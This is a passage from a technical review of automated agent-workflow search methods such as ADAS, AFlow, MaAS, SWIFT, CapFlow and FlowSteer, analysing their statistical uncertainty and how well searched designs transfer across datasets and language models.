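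Each agent answered every GPQA and ARC question five times, and the intervals are probably too narrow. They extend 3.2 points either way on GPQA and 3.9 on ARC, the widths you would get if all 830 GPQA answers and 300 ARC answers were independent. But five answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the intervals should extend 7.2 and 8.7 points either way, because there would be only 166 and 60 independent results. The correct widths lie between these two cases.

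The re-test reports a mean and a spread over three runs. Self-consistency with GPT-5 scored 87.35 ± 1.04 on GPQA, for example. All three runs used the same 166 questions, so the 1.04 does not include the luck of drawing those questions, which alone could move the score by about 5 points either way. It is also unclear whether each of the three runs of an automated method included a new search. (For GPT-4o on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the spreads for all six automated systems just repeat the mean, as in 4.37 ± 4.37, so they are clearly a copying error.)

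The AFlow paper averages three runs of the finished workflow, which reduces the effect of randomness in the answers, but its main table has no error bars. The MaAS results have none either.

None of the four papers reports how much the final test score varies between repeated searches. This is the variation that matters most to someone who wants to use the method, because they will run a new search and get a different design.

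AFlow's MATH log gives some idea of how much scores can vary between implementations of the same idea. Starting from the workflow of round 2, the optimizer proposed adding a voting step three times, in exactly the same words, but the code or prompts it wrote evidently differed. The three resulting workflows scored 47.2, 52.4 and 52.8 on the same 119 problems. This 5.5-point spread is nearly as large as the gain from the whole search, which raised the score from 48.7 to 55.1. A search that produced only the weakest version might have abandoned voting and ended with a different workflow.

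This variation also weakens comparisons between versions of one search method. Hu and colleagues reran Meta Agent Search from an empty archive instead of one containing handcrafted designs, and found a better mathematics agent. They suggest that the empty archive encouraged more varied exploration. But they apparently ran only one search per condition, so the difference could just as well be ordinary variation between searches.

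Measuring it would mean repeating the whole search, say five times, and testing the best design from each. This is affordable with small models. In the tests by Zhang, Niu and colleagues, one AFlow search on MATH with GPT-4o-mini cost $22.50, so five would cost about $110.

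## Transfer across datasets

A test split contains new problems, but they come from the same benchmark as the search problems. In a transfer test, researchers run the search on a source dataset, freeze the result and run it without further tuning on a target dataset. The backbone stays the same. (Moving a design to another backbone, as Hu and colleagues also did, is a separate test.)

### What stays frozen

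For ADAS and AFlow, freezing the result means running the same code and prompts on the target dataset. A frozen MaAS controller can still assemble a system for each new query. Some newer methods freeze a language model or its prompt, then have the model write a new workflow for the target dataset.

The more a frozen system can adapt to new problems, the harder it is to tell what transferred. A MaAS controller trained on programming problems can still choose self-consistency for a mathematics problem, because people put self-consistency on its list of operators. An untrained controller could make the same choice. Measuring what training contributes on a new dataset would require running an untrained controller on it too, and the MaAS paper doesn't report such a test.

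### The share of the gain kept

Let *B* be the score of a baseline on the target dataset, *N* the score of the native design, which the method found on the target itself, and *T* the score of the transferred design. The share of the gain kept is

$$\text{share} = \frac{T - B}{N - B}$$

A transfer test needs both the baseline score *B* and the native score *N*. The backbone solves many of the problems by itself, so a design that has lost nearly all its benefit can still score well, and this goes unnoticed without *B*. *N* is needed to tell how much a search on the target would have added.

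Zhang, Niu and colleagues tested three transfers in early 2025, with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone. MaAS scored 50.27 on MATH when trained on HumanEval and 51.82 when trained on MATH itself, while a plain call to the model scored 46.29. The transferred system therefore kept 72% of the gain over a plain call (3.98 of 5.53 points). AFlow's HumanEval workflow scored 47.15 on MATH, compared with 51.28 for the workflow designed for MATH. It kept 92% of the score but only 17% of the gain over a plain call. Five-sample self-consistency, which needs no search, scored higher than the transferred workflow, at 47.91.

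The table gives all three transfers. GPTSwarm is an older method that optimises the connections in a graph of agents. Each cell shows the transferred score, the native score and the share of the gain over a plain call.

| | MATH → GSM8K | GSM8K → MATH | HumanEval → MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call | 87.45 | 46.29 | 46.29 |
| Self-consistency | 87.57 | 47.91 | 47.91 |
| GPTSwarm | 89.96 / 89.14 (149%) | 45.18 / 47.88 (−70%) | 47.92 / 47.88 (103%) |
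| AFlow | 91.95 / 91.16 (121%) | 49.39 / 51.28 (62%) | 47.15 / 51.28 (17%) |
| MaAS | 92.80 / 92.30 (110%) | 51.02 / 51.82 (86%) | 50.27 / 51.82 (72%) |

The shares are much less certain than they look, because each is a ratio of two small differences. GPTSwarm kept all its gain on MATH when transferred from HumanEval but lost more than all of it when transferred from GSM8K, which is much closer to MATH. Its native gain on MATH is only 1.59 points, or about eight problems, so both percentages are mostly noise. AFlow's 17% corresponds to about four problems out of 486. Five more correct answers would have raised it to 38%, and five fewer would have lowered it to −3%.

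The table suggests that a controller that reads each query copes better with a new kind of problem than a fixed workflow does. On the HumanEval → MATH transfer, MaAS beat AFlow by 3.1 points, or 15 problems. But treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points around that difference, so the evidence is weak.

### Transfer within one skill

All three systems did better on GSM8K after a search on MATH than after a search on GSM8K. The differences are 0.5 to 0.8 points, or five to nine problems out of 1,055, and chance could produce a difference of about 2.3 points. The transferred designs are therefore probably no better than those found on GSM8K. But these results are also no evidence that a search on GSM8K finds anything a search on MATH would miss.

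A plausible reason for this is that MATH gives the optimizer more mistakes to learn from. A plain call to GPT-4o-mini fails about 33 of the 264 GSM8K search problems and about 64 of the 119 MATH ones, so MATH provides about twice as many mistakes with fewer than half as many problems to run. A workflow that votes and checks its arithmetic also does little harm on easy problems, though it costs more to run.

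*HierFlow*, from July 2026, reports the opposite result. ADAS and AutoFlow, an earlier search method, lost 1.9 and 2.0 points when transferred from MATH to GSM8K, 2.6 and 2.9 from HumanEval to MBPP, and 3.9 and 4.0 from HumanEval to HotpotQA. The losses grow with the distance between the datasets. But ADAS may not have beaten a plain model call on GSM8K even without transfer. Its native score there works out to 86.35, close to the 86.12 in the MaAS paper, where a plain call scored 87.45.

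JudgeFlow's transfers are also within one skill, with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone. Ma and colleagues report that a workflow found on MATH scored 92.89 on GSM8K, against 93.0 for the native design and 87.8 for a plain call, so it kept 98% of the native design's gain over the plain call. The workflow found on MBPP scored 93.89 on HumanEval, against 93.4 for the native design and 87.0 for a plain call, so it kept 108% of the gain. AFlow's MBPP workflow scored 90.84 on HumanEval, four problems out of 131 behind JudgeFlow's. A paired test on this split needs a lead of at least six problems to show a significant difference.

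The JudgeFlow paper reports 91.95 for AFlow on MATH → GSM8K, the same number as the MaAS paper, so Ma and colleagues very probably copied it. AFlow kept 121% of the gain if the plain and native scores also come from the MaAS paper, but 180% if they come from the JudgeFlow paper, where native AFlow scored only 90.1. The share is meaningful only if the transferred, plain and native scores all come from the same set-up.

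Hand-written code also helps workflows transfer between programming benchmarks. In AFlow's operator library, the test operator takes the dataset's name as an argument and looks up the matching tests. An unchanged AFlow workflow from MBPP therefore runs the docstring examples when it is applied to HumanEval. For a programming dataset missing from that lookup, someone would first have to write an entry.

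### From translated word problems to other subjects

The ADAS paper tests transfer to a wider range of datasets. In 2024, Hu and colleagues took the three best agents from their search on MGSM and ran them on seven other datasets, with GPT-3.5 as the backbone. Some of these datasets require the same skill and answer format as MGSM, while others require a different skill and a different kind of answer.

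In the table, "top MGSM agent" is the agent with the highest score on MGSM, the one a user would pick. "Best of three" is the highest score among the three agents on the target dataset. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and ASDiv is a set of elementary word problems.

| Target | Relation to MGSM | Best handcrafted design | Top MGSM agent | Best of three | Native agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
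| GSM8K | same kind of problem, in English | 43.6 | 69.5 | 69.5 | – |
| GSM-Hard | same, with larger numbers | 18.0 | 31.2 | 31.2 | – |
| SVAMP | shorter word problems | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | – |
| ASDiv | shorter word problems | 89.2 | 91.8 | 91.8 | – |
| DROP | questions about a passage | 65.8 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 79.4 |
| MMLU | multiple choice, general knowledge | 65.9 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| GPQA | multiple choice, science | 31.6 | 28.6 | 29.9 | 34.6 |

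The gains on DROP are the most interesting, because an agent from a mathematics search beat every handcrafted design on a reading test. Measured against the best handcrafted design, the top MGSM agent kept 34% of the native gain and the best of the three kept 45%. The two tasks are more alike than they sound, though, since many DROP questions require counting or subtracting numbers from the passage.

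The agents did not clearly transfer to the two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and GPQA. Hu and colleagues describe their agents as better than the baselines on MMLU and level with them on GPQA. The MMLU claim holds only if one picks the best of the three agents after seeing their MMLU scores. The top MGSM agent scored below all seven handcrafted designs on MMLU, although the gaps are within the error bars.

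The largest lead, 25.9 points, is on GSM8K, but this is also the least surprising transfer. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into ten other languages, so the held-out dataset differs mainly in language, and some of the same problems may appear in both samples.

### A baseline of 34.9

The lead on GSM8K also depends on a very weak baseline. GPT-3.5 with chain of thought scored 34.9, but OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report gives 57.1 for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt. The prompts differ, and the model versions may too, but it is hard to attribute a 22-point gap to those differences alone.

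The appendix of the ADAS paper also reports that chain of thought, with the same backbone and framework, scored 77.8 on SVAMP and 88.9 on ASDiv. GSM8K problems take more steps, so a lower score is normal, but a drop of more than 40 points suggests that something in the set-up hurt performance on longer calculations. The cause could be the prompt, the output format or the way the framework reads the answer. The paper doesn't discuss this.

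Hu and colleagues ran the baselines in the same framework as the searched agents, which is fair in one sense. But a search can gain points by working around a weakness in the framework, and those points would disappear once someone fixed it. The top agent's lead would be about 12 points against a baseline of 57.1. The same agent leads by 3.0 points on SVAMP and 2.6 on ASDiv, where the baselines look normal. These two leads are probably better estimates of what the transferred design adds to GPT-3.5 on short word problems, although easy problems also leave less room for a gain.

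### Writing the workflow in one pass

If similar datasets lead to similar designs, a language model might be able to write a good workflow for a new dataset from examples, without any search. Du, Liu and colleagues tested this idea in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (April 2026) with a method called SWIFT.

SWIFT starts with the records of earlier workflow searches on other datasets. For each search, a model compares the best workflow with a poor one and one that scored zero, along with their error logs. It then writes heuristics about which operators to combine and when, and output contracts that fix the format each step must deliver, such as a bare number without units. SWIFT puts this advice, the operator descriptions, the best workflows from the other datasets and a short description of the target dataset into one prompt, and GPT-4o-mini writes the whole workflow in a single call.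 The prompt includes nothing from the target's own search.

In the GSM8K workflow, the executor writes three solutions, a vote picks one, and a last step extracts the number. The MATH workflow is the same except that the last step puts the answer in a box. For HumanEval, SWIFT generated a loop that tests the program and repairs it up to twice.

With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, SWIFT scored 94.31 on GSM8K, 55.14 on MATH, 95.42 on HumanEval and 83.28 on MBPP. Du and colleagues conclude that it beats AFlow on every benchmark, but they took AFlow's scores from the MaAS paper. In its own paper, AFlow averaged 81.95 on these four benchmarks with a stronger model as optimizer, while SWIFT averaged 82.04. It is safer to conclude that SWIFT matches a well-run search. That is still striking for a single call, although the prompt for GSM8K could include a workflow for MATH, and the prompt for HumanEval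 could include one for MBPP.

The SWIFT paper's best-known claim is that the method keeps over 93% of its performance when random strings replace all the operator names. Du and colleagues infer that the examples teach the model how to connect the steps, and that the meaning of the names hardly matters. However, the 93% is a share of SWIFT's score, not of its gain over a plain call to GPT-4o-mini, which already reaches 89% of that score. The next table gives both measures, averaged over the four benchmarks. The plain-call scores are those in the paper's main table, which also come from the MaAS paper.

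| What the prompt contains | Average score | Percentage of the full score | Share of the gain over a plain call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWIFT | 82.04 | 100% | 100% |
| No heuristics | 78.27 | 95% | 58% |
| No output contracts | 77.94 | 95% | 54% |
| Random operator names | 77.09 | 94% | 44% |
| Examples from the wrong domain | 73.61 | 90% | 5% |
| (Plain call, no workflow) | 73.16 | 89% | 0% |
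| No examples | 62.71 | 76% | negative |
| Examples with their lines shuffled | 62.05 | 76% | negative |

SWIFT lost more than half of its gain with random names, and shuffling the lines of the examples pushed its score below that of a plain call. Both the names and the structure of the examples therefore matter.

Examples from other domains barely helped SWIFT. When the prompt for a programming dataset contained only such examples, it scored 87.02 on HumanEval and 70.38 on MBPP, about the same as a plain call or slightly lower. This agrees with AFlow's 17% when transferring from HumanEval to MATH. Du and colleagues point out one reason why mathematics designs suit programming badly. Voting works when correct answers look the same, as numbers do, but two correct programs almost never match word for word, so programming workflows need to run tests instead.

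The scores without examples also show how much depends on the answer format. GSM8K fell only to 91.19, but MATH fell to 2.47, or 12 correct answers out of 486. A plain call solves 46% of these MATH problems, so the workflow can't have failed for lack of mathematical ability. The grader probably couldn't read its answers. Moving a design from GSM8K to MATH therefore makes the mathematics harder and changes the answer format, and a low score alone doesn't show which change caused the failure.

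SWIFT also wrote workflows for datasets absent from its records. The gain over a plain call was 14.8 points on SVAMP, 27.0 on AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics), 6.3 on AIME and 2.7 on BigCodeBench, a set of harder programming tasks. These datasets have no native designs for comparison, so the share of a native design's gain that SWIFT achieved is unknown. On AIME, the gain was three more problems solved out of 48. On BigCodeBench, Du and colleagues attribute 71% of the failures to missing Python packages, so the small gain there is weak evidence about the workflow.

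AQuA also has an example of transfer doing harm. In one puzzle, the price of each fruit is three times the number of letters in its name, so an orange costs 18 and a grape 15. The workflow, which used instructions from arithmetic datasets, looked for a relation between the prices and answered 20 for a mango instead of 15. Du and colleagues attribute the error to the transferred instructions, but they don't report whether a plain model call solves the puzzle.

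### Training a model to write workflows

Another approach is to train the designer on several domains and test it on one it has not seen. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this in *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation* (February 2026) with CapFlow, a version of the small open model Llama-3.2-3B. They collected more than 180 workflows for six datasets, with records of which problems each one solved, and trained the model to prefer the successful ones.

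CapFlow adds eight small sets of weight adjustments to the model. For each query, a separate network picks three of the eight and sets how strongly to apply them. Each set is meant to represent a reusable skill, such as checking an answer or combining several answers. The adjusted model then writes a workflow for that query in one pass, and GPT-4o-mini executes it.

The next table compares CapFlow trained on all three domains (reading, programming and mathematics) with CapFlow trained without the target's domain. AFlow's native scores come from the same paper.

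| Target | Plain call | Trained on all domains | Trained without this domain | Share of the gain kept | Native AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.54 | 88.12 | 86.37 | 73% | 85.87 |
| DROP | 81.37 | 87.12 | 86.25 | 85% | 85.75 |
| HumanEval | 90.07 | 96.18 | 93.89 | 63% | 93.89 |
| MBPP | 70.67 | 83.28 | 82.11 | 91% | 82.99 |
| GSM8K | 90.14 | 94.97 | 92.51 | 49% | 93.93 |
| MATH | 51.64 | 59.87 | 54.32 | 33% | 57.40 |

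These shares are far higher than the 5% SWIFT kept with examples from the wrong domain. The gap is largest on MBPP, where CapFlow kept 91% of its gain and SWIFT scored below a plain call. Both systems' prompts describe the available operators, so although CapFlow's trained model may infer from the descriptions that a test operator is useful for programs, that may not explain the gap.

A simpler explanation is that the two papers held out different data. The column headings in the CapFlow paper indicate that whole domains were missing from the training data, but the text describes leaving out one dataset at a time. If HumanEval stayed in the training data when MBPP was the target, 91% on MBPP would be unremarkable. The mathematics results fit a cross-domain test better, because CapFlow scored only 0.6 points above the 53.70 of self-consistency on MATH.

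Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested CapFlow on science questions, a domain absent from its training data. It scored 41.60 on SciBench and 42.41 on GPQA, compared with 28.40 and 34.16 for a plain call and 41.40 and 42.18 for AFlow with 20 rounds of search. CapFlow thus appears to have done as well as a search without having seen any science workflows, and this is the strongest cross-domain result in the paper.

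*AdaptFlow* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement to freeze the design. It groups the training problems by meaning, improves a workflow separately for each group, and merges the improvements into one shared workflow. At test time, it groups the new questions in the same way. A model then reads a sample from each group, without the answers, describes what the group has in common, and adapts the shared workflow to that description.

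This is a reasonable way to use a design in practice, because users can usually see their own questions. But unlike a frozen workflow, the method has access to part of the test input before it answers. Its scores therefore belong in a separate column from those of frozen designs, and a plain model call should get the same group description in its prompt.

### Testing every pair

The experiments so far cover a few transfers that the researchers chose. A more informative test uses every dataset as both source and target. *AutoRefine* (2026) does this for a method that turns records of earlier agent runs into a repository of reusable artifacts. The tasks come from SkillFlow and span five professional fields. For each field, the method built a repository, which was then frozen and tested on all five.

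All 25 combinations improved on the baseline, which had no repository. Repositories added 14.20 points on average in their own field and 6.99 in the others, so transfer to another field kept 49% of the gain. The average hides large differences between targets:

| Target field | Baseline | Gain from its own repository | Average gain from the other four | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and economics | 52.4 | 15.8 | 6.8 | 43% |
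| Operations and supply chain | 72.6 | 13.9 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 72.3 | 15.6 | 9.0 | 58% |
| Governance and strategy | 80.4 | 16.0 | 5.6 | 35% |
| Data and documents | 78.4 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 88% |

Transfer also depends on the direction. The healthcare repository added 1.4 points to operations tasks, while the operations repository added 6.8 to healthcare tasks. On data and documents, the healthcare repository slightly outperformed the native one, 10.1 points to 9.7. Testing only one transfer, such as HumanEval → MATH, can't show these differences.

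The choice of target dataset will matter more as backbones improve. MaAS, JudgeFlow, SWIFT and CapFlow all ran their workflows on GPT-4o-mini. With a leading backbone of late 2026, the share of the gain on GSM8K or HumanEval would be a ratio of two numbers close to zero. Repeating these tests will require target datasets on which a plain call still often fails.

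## Transfer across language models

Researchers can also freeze a finished design and run it on the same dataset with a different language model as the executor. This test matters because searches usually use a cheap executor, while users want to run the finished design on a better model. Models also go out of date quickly.

### What changes and what stays

Replacing the optimizer is a different experiment. It changes which design the search finds, so it tests the search.

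Some systems mix several models. LLM-Blender, a handcrafted baseline in the MaAS paper, collects answers from two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of Qwen-2.5-72B and one of Llama-3.1-70B, then ranks and merges them. It has no single backbone to replace, and its score is weak evidence of how the same structure would perform with one model.

Results on several language models are easy to misread as evidence that a design transfers. If the researchers ran a new search for each model, the results are evidence that the search method works with various models, but they don't show whether any one design does.

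### The full grid

To find out how well designs transfer, researchers could run a search with each of several models and then run every resulting design on every model. With three models, the results would fill this grid:

| | Run by model A | Run by model B | Run by model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call | plain | plain | plain |
| Best handcrafted design | handcrafted | handcrafted | handcrafted |
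| Design found with A | native | transferred | transferred |
| Design found with B | transferred | native | transferred |
| Design found with C | transferred | transferred | native |

The useful comparisons are within columns, where the model is the same and only the design differs. Each column contains the plain, native and transferred scores needed to calculate the share of the gain kept after transfer.

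Differences along a row mostly reflect the strength of the models. On HumanEval, for example, a plain call scored 87.0 with GPT-4o-mini and 93.9 with GPT-4o, so if a design's score rises by seven points after the same switch, the gain may come entirely from the stronger model.

A careful version of the grid would also repeat each search, because two searches with the same model can produce designs that score several points apart, and a single native design may be unusually good by chance. Most published tests fill in only part of the grid, with one search per row.

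### AFlow's two HumanEval workflows

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues ran AFlow's search on HumanEval twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as executor and once with DeepSeek-V2.5, an open model from 2024. They then tested the two resulting workflows on four models and averaged the scores over three runs on the 131 test problems.

| Executor | Plain call | Self-consistency | Best handcrafted design | Workflow found with GPT-4o-mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
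|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 94.7 (native) | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 (native) |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

Workflows transferred much better from GPT-4o-mini to DeepSeek-V2.5 than in the other direction. With the GPT-4o-mini workflow, DeepSeek-V2.5 gained 5.3 points over a plain call, 87% of the 6.1 points it gained with its own workflow. With the DeepSeek workflow, GPT-4o-mini gained 3.8 points, 49% of the 7.7 it gained with its own, and scored below self-consistency. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues take the second result as a sign that different models need different workflows to do their best.

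That may be true, but the evidence is thin. On GPT-4o-mini the native workflow solved 124 problems and the transferred one 119, a lead of five, which is one problem short of significance on this split. The temperature also changed with the model. The team ran DeepSeek-V2.5 at temperature 1 and the other models at 0, so a workflow that relied on varied drafts would get less variety on GPT-4o-mini.

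The table has no workflows designed for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the value of a new search for them is unknown. The GPT-4o-mini workflow beats the best handcrafted design by 1.5 points on both models, or two problems out of 131. The DeepSeek workflow leads by one problem on each. All four comparisons favor the transferred workflows, but they use the same 131 problems, so they are far from independent. The lead over a plain call is six problems on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three on GPT-4o.

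### Gains over a plain call only

Zhang, Niu and colleagues trained MaAS with GPT-4o-mini and then ran it on two open models of 2024.

| Benchmark | Executor | Plain call | With MaAS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4o-mini (native) | 87.08 | 92.85 | 5.77 |
| HumanEval | Qwen-2.5-72B | 85.60 | 90.14 | 4.54 |
| HumanEval | Llama-3.1-70B | 80.06 | 85.26 | 5.20 |
| MATH subset | GPT-4o-mini (native) | 46.29 | 51.82 | 5.53 |
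| MATH subset | Qwen-2.5-72B | 63.80 | 69.35 | 5.55 |
| MATH subset | Llama-3.1-70B | 31.93 | 42.97 | 11.04 |

The gains on the new models are about as large as the native gains, except on MATH with Llama, where the gain is 11 points, twice the native gain. That is about 54 of the 486 problems, too many to be due to chance. But the table has no MaAS controller trained with Llama, so 11 points might be nearly all that MaAS can add to this model or only half of it. The table also has no results for handcrafted designs on the new models, and a simple vote over five samples might have achieved part of the same gain.

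The ensemble operator in MaAS makes the result even harder to interpret. It follows LLM-Blender and merges answers from three agents "from different sources". The paper doesn't specify which models the operator used in this test. If they stayed the same when the rest of the system moved to Llama, some calls went to models much better at MATH than Llama, and part of the 11 points would come from mixing models.

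MaAS also cannot adjust to a new executor, because its controller has no information about the model that will run the operators. The controller learned when to stop early from GPT-4o-mini's successes and failures, so a query that is easy for GPT-4o-mini gets the same short workflow on Llama, which fails more often.

*Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar table for CE-Graph, a method that groups a workflow's failures into clusters and edits the workflow to fix the largest one. The table covers the same two benchmarks and the same two open models, and it lists higher scores for CE-Graph than for MaAS in every transferred cell. However, the caption describes the CE-Graph scores on Qwen and Llama as "target projections" that still have to be replaced with real data, so they are not evidence about transfer in either direction. The paper nevertheless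 calls the transfer strong. The caption of its table on transfer between datasets contains the same warning.

### ADAS agents on ARC

Hu and colleagues took the three agents that had scored highest on ARC with GPT-3.5 and ran them on three other models. The table compares these agents with the main handcrafted designs. Scores are percentages of correct answers on 60 puzzles, with five attempts at each.

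| Design | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Self-consistency | 8.0 | 5.3 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
| Self-refinement | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement Agent | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

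The best searched agent beat the best handcrafted design on every new model, by 37.0 to 23.0 on GPT-4 and by 48.3 to 39.3 on Claude Sonnet. The Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent achieved both winning scores, although it had scored lowest of the three searched agents on GPT-3.5. Choosing the top agent from the search would have given worse results. That agent still beat the best handcrafted design by seven points on GPT-4, but it scored slightly below self-refinement on Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet.

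The order of the three agents reversed on all three new models. They had nearly tied on GPT-3.5, where the top agent gave only three more correct answers out of 300 than the third. The GPT-3.5 scores therefore did not reliably identify a best agent, and the differences between the agents became clear only on the stronger models.

Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-3.5 is poor at judging and improving its own answers, and so needs elaborate help that better models can do without. The top GPT-3.5 agent has a complex feedback mechanism, while the agent that did best on other models has simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. Handcrafted designs fit this explanation. Self-refinement, which depends on a model's ability to judge and improve its own answers, scored 0.7 points higher than chain of thought on GPT-3.5 and 14.0 points higher on Claude Sonnet.

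The baseline has to change with the model. Self-consistency was the best handcrafted design on GPT-3.5, but using it as the baseline on Claude Sonnet would make the lead 22 points instead of 9.

The 9-point lead is uncertain, with a 95% margin of error between ±8 and ±18 points, depending on how often the five answers to each puzzle agree. The 14-point lead on GPT-4 is more solid, with a margin between ±7 and ±16 points. Both leads also benefit from choosing the best of three agents after seeing the results. Hu and colleagues did not run a search with GPT-4 or Claude Sonnet executing the agents, so it is unknown how much of the gain from searching directly on those models the transferred agents kept.

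### Rebuilding the workflow for each model

In *FlowSteer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model, the designer, to build a workflow for each problem, and a separate executor runs it. They freeze the designer rather than a workflow.

The designer starts from an empty graph and makes one edit per turn. It can add, delete or change an operator, write its prompt, or arrange steps in parallel, in a branch or in a loop. After each edit, the environment checks the graph and returns execution feedback, which the designer uses to choose its next edit. When the designer marks the graph as finished, the executor runs it and produces the answer. One workflow splits a problem into parts, has three agents work in parallel, then verifies and combines their results. Training rewards the designer for sound workflows that lead to correct answers and leaves the executor fixed.

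For the transfer test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues froze the designer and replaced the executor. The feedback during construction came from the new model, so the designer could respond to that model's mistakes and build a different graph. But when AFlow's workflow moves to another model, the new model has to follow a sequence of steps chosen to suit the old one.

FlowSteer tests transfer from three training executors to six target models, most of them much newer than those in the earlier papers. Each score is an average over twelve datasets of mathematics, programming and question answering.

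| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without FlowSteer | 72.93 | 78.37 | 77.51 | 66.42 | 58.25 | 60.56 |
| Trained with GPT-OSS-120B | 82.63 | 87.23 | 86.93 | 80.60 (native) | 72.37 | 76.81 |
| Trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.77 (native) | 89.86 | 87.25 | 79.98 | 73.06 | 77.32 |
| Trained with Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.59 | 91.98 (native) | 89.46 | 80.11 | 73.54 | 77.58 |

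Every designer improved every target, by 8.9 to 17.0 points. For the three targets with a native designer, the transferred designers kept 65% to 97% of the native designer's gain, averaging 83%. The designer trained with GPT-OSS-120B and moved to Claude Opus 4.5 kept the smallest share. The two designers moved to GPT-OSS-120B lost almost none of the gain.

The native designer scored highest in all three columns that have one, by 0.5 to 4.8 points. With 1,438 test problems, the margin of error for the difference between two scores is about 3 points, so only the largest of these leads clearly exceeds chance. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the other eleven sets have 128 each, but all twelve sets count equally, so one AIME problem counts about four times as much as any other. On Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, which have no native designers, the designer trained with Claude Opus 4.5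 did best, though by small margins. Zhang, Liu and colleagues believe that a stronger executor gives more reliable feedback in training, which makes it easier to tell good edits from bad ones.

It is less clear how much of this is the transfer of something learned. In a separate comparison on GPT-4o-mini, an untrained designer with the same tools gained 6.0 points over the plain model, and the trained designer gained 16.4, so more than a third of the gain was available without any training. The FlowSteer grid has no row for the untrained designer, which would separate the effect of training from the gain available without it on all six targets. It also has no row for the graphs built for GPT-OSS-120B and replayed unchanged on Claude Opus 4.5, which would measure the value of rebuilding them.

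### Self-modifying agents and harnesses

When agents rewrite their own code, a change of model can affect the rewriting or the task solving. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent that has tools for running shell commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from the archive analyses its own benchmark logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both rewrote the agents and solved the tasks, and the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did the rewriting but OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

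The equivalent of the workflow tests is to freeze the final agent and replace only the model that solves the tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the features their search discovered transfer across models. This is plausible because many of these features, such as better editing tools and better handling of long contexts, could help most models. They also warn that a testing tool optimised for one set-up may confuse an agent in another. A fair test must also run the original simple agent on the new model, because a stronger model would raise that agent's score too.

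*Meta-Harness* (March 2026) extends the idea to whole harnesses. It reports that a search with Claude Code found harnesses for mathematics problems that also work on models the search never used, and that users could keep these harnesses for future, stronger models. The search also produced harnesses for TerminalBench-2, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal. These beat a hand-engineered agent, Terminus-KIRA, on Claude Opus 4.6 and ranked first among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Good results on both models count as transfer only if a harness found with one ran unchanged on the other.

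*Meta-Harness* argues that overfitting is easier to detect in code than in a model's weights, because a reader can spot brittle chains of conditions or hard-coded answers. Reading the code helps detect overfitting to a dataset, but overfitting to a model is harder to see, since a prompt or retry limit that suits only one model can look sensible.

The most recent evidence, from November 2026, is also the least favourable to transfer. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a method that builds harnesses for software security agents and tests them on SEC-bench, a security benchmark. The table gives the change in success rate when a model switches from its base harness to one the method built.

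| Harness built for | Model that runs it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B (native) | +32.2 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Nemotron-3.5 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Nemotron-3.5 | −3.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 |

The Muse-Glimmer harness kept 76% of the native gain on Gemma-4-31B but substantially hurt GPT-OSS-120B's performance. *Reinforcement Building* attributes this difference to the harness's general repair procedures, which the weaker Gemma model lacks. A model that already has good procedures gains nothing from them, and the harness may hinder it. Every model did best with its own harness, and the paper recommends building one for each model, which takes a few hundred training episodes.

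Two differences from the workflow papers help explain the losses. First, the baseline here is a working agent with its own harness, which is harder to beat than a plain call. Second, the harness stays fixed, whereas FlowSteer's designers rebuild the workflow. They kept about 96% of the native gain when they moved to the same GPT-OSS-120B, but the tasks are very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

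### Do gains shrink as models improve?

Whether weaker or stronger models gain more points from a transferred design depends on the benchmark. The next table shows the gains from transferred designs for one weaker and one stronger target model in each of four tests. The last column divides the gain by the percentage of problems that the baseline failed, which gives the share of failures that the design removed.

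| Test | Target model | Baseline score | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
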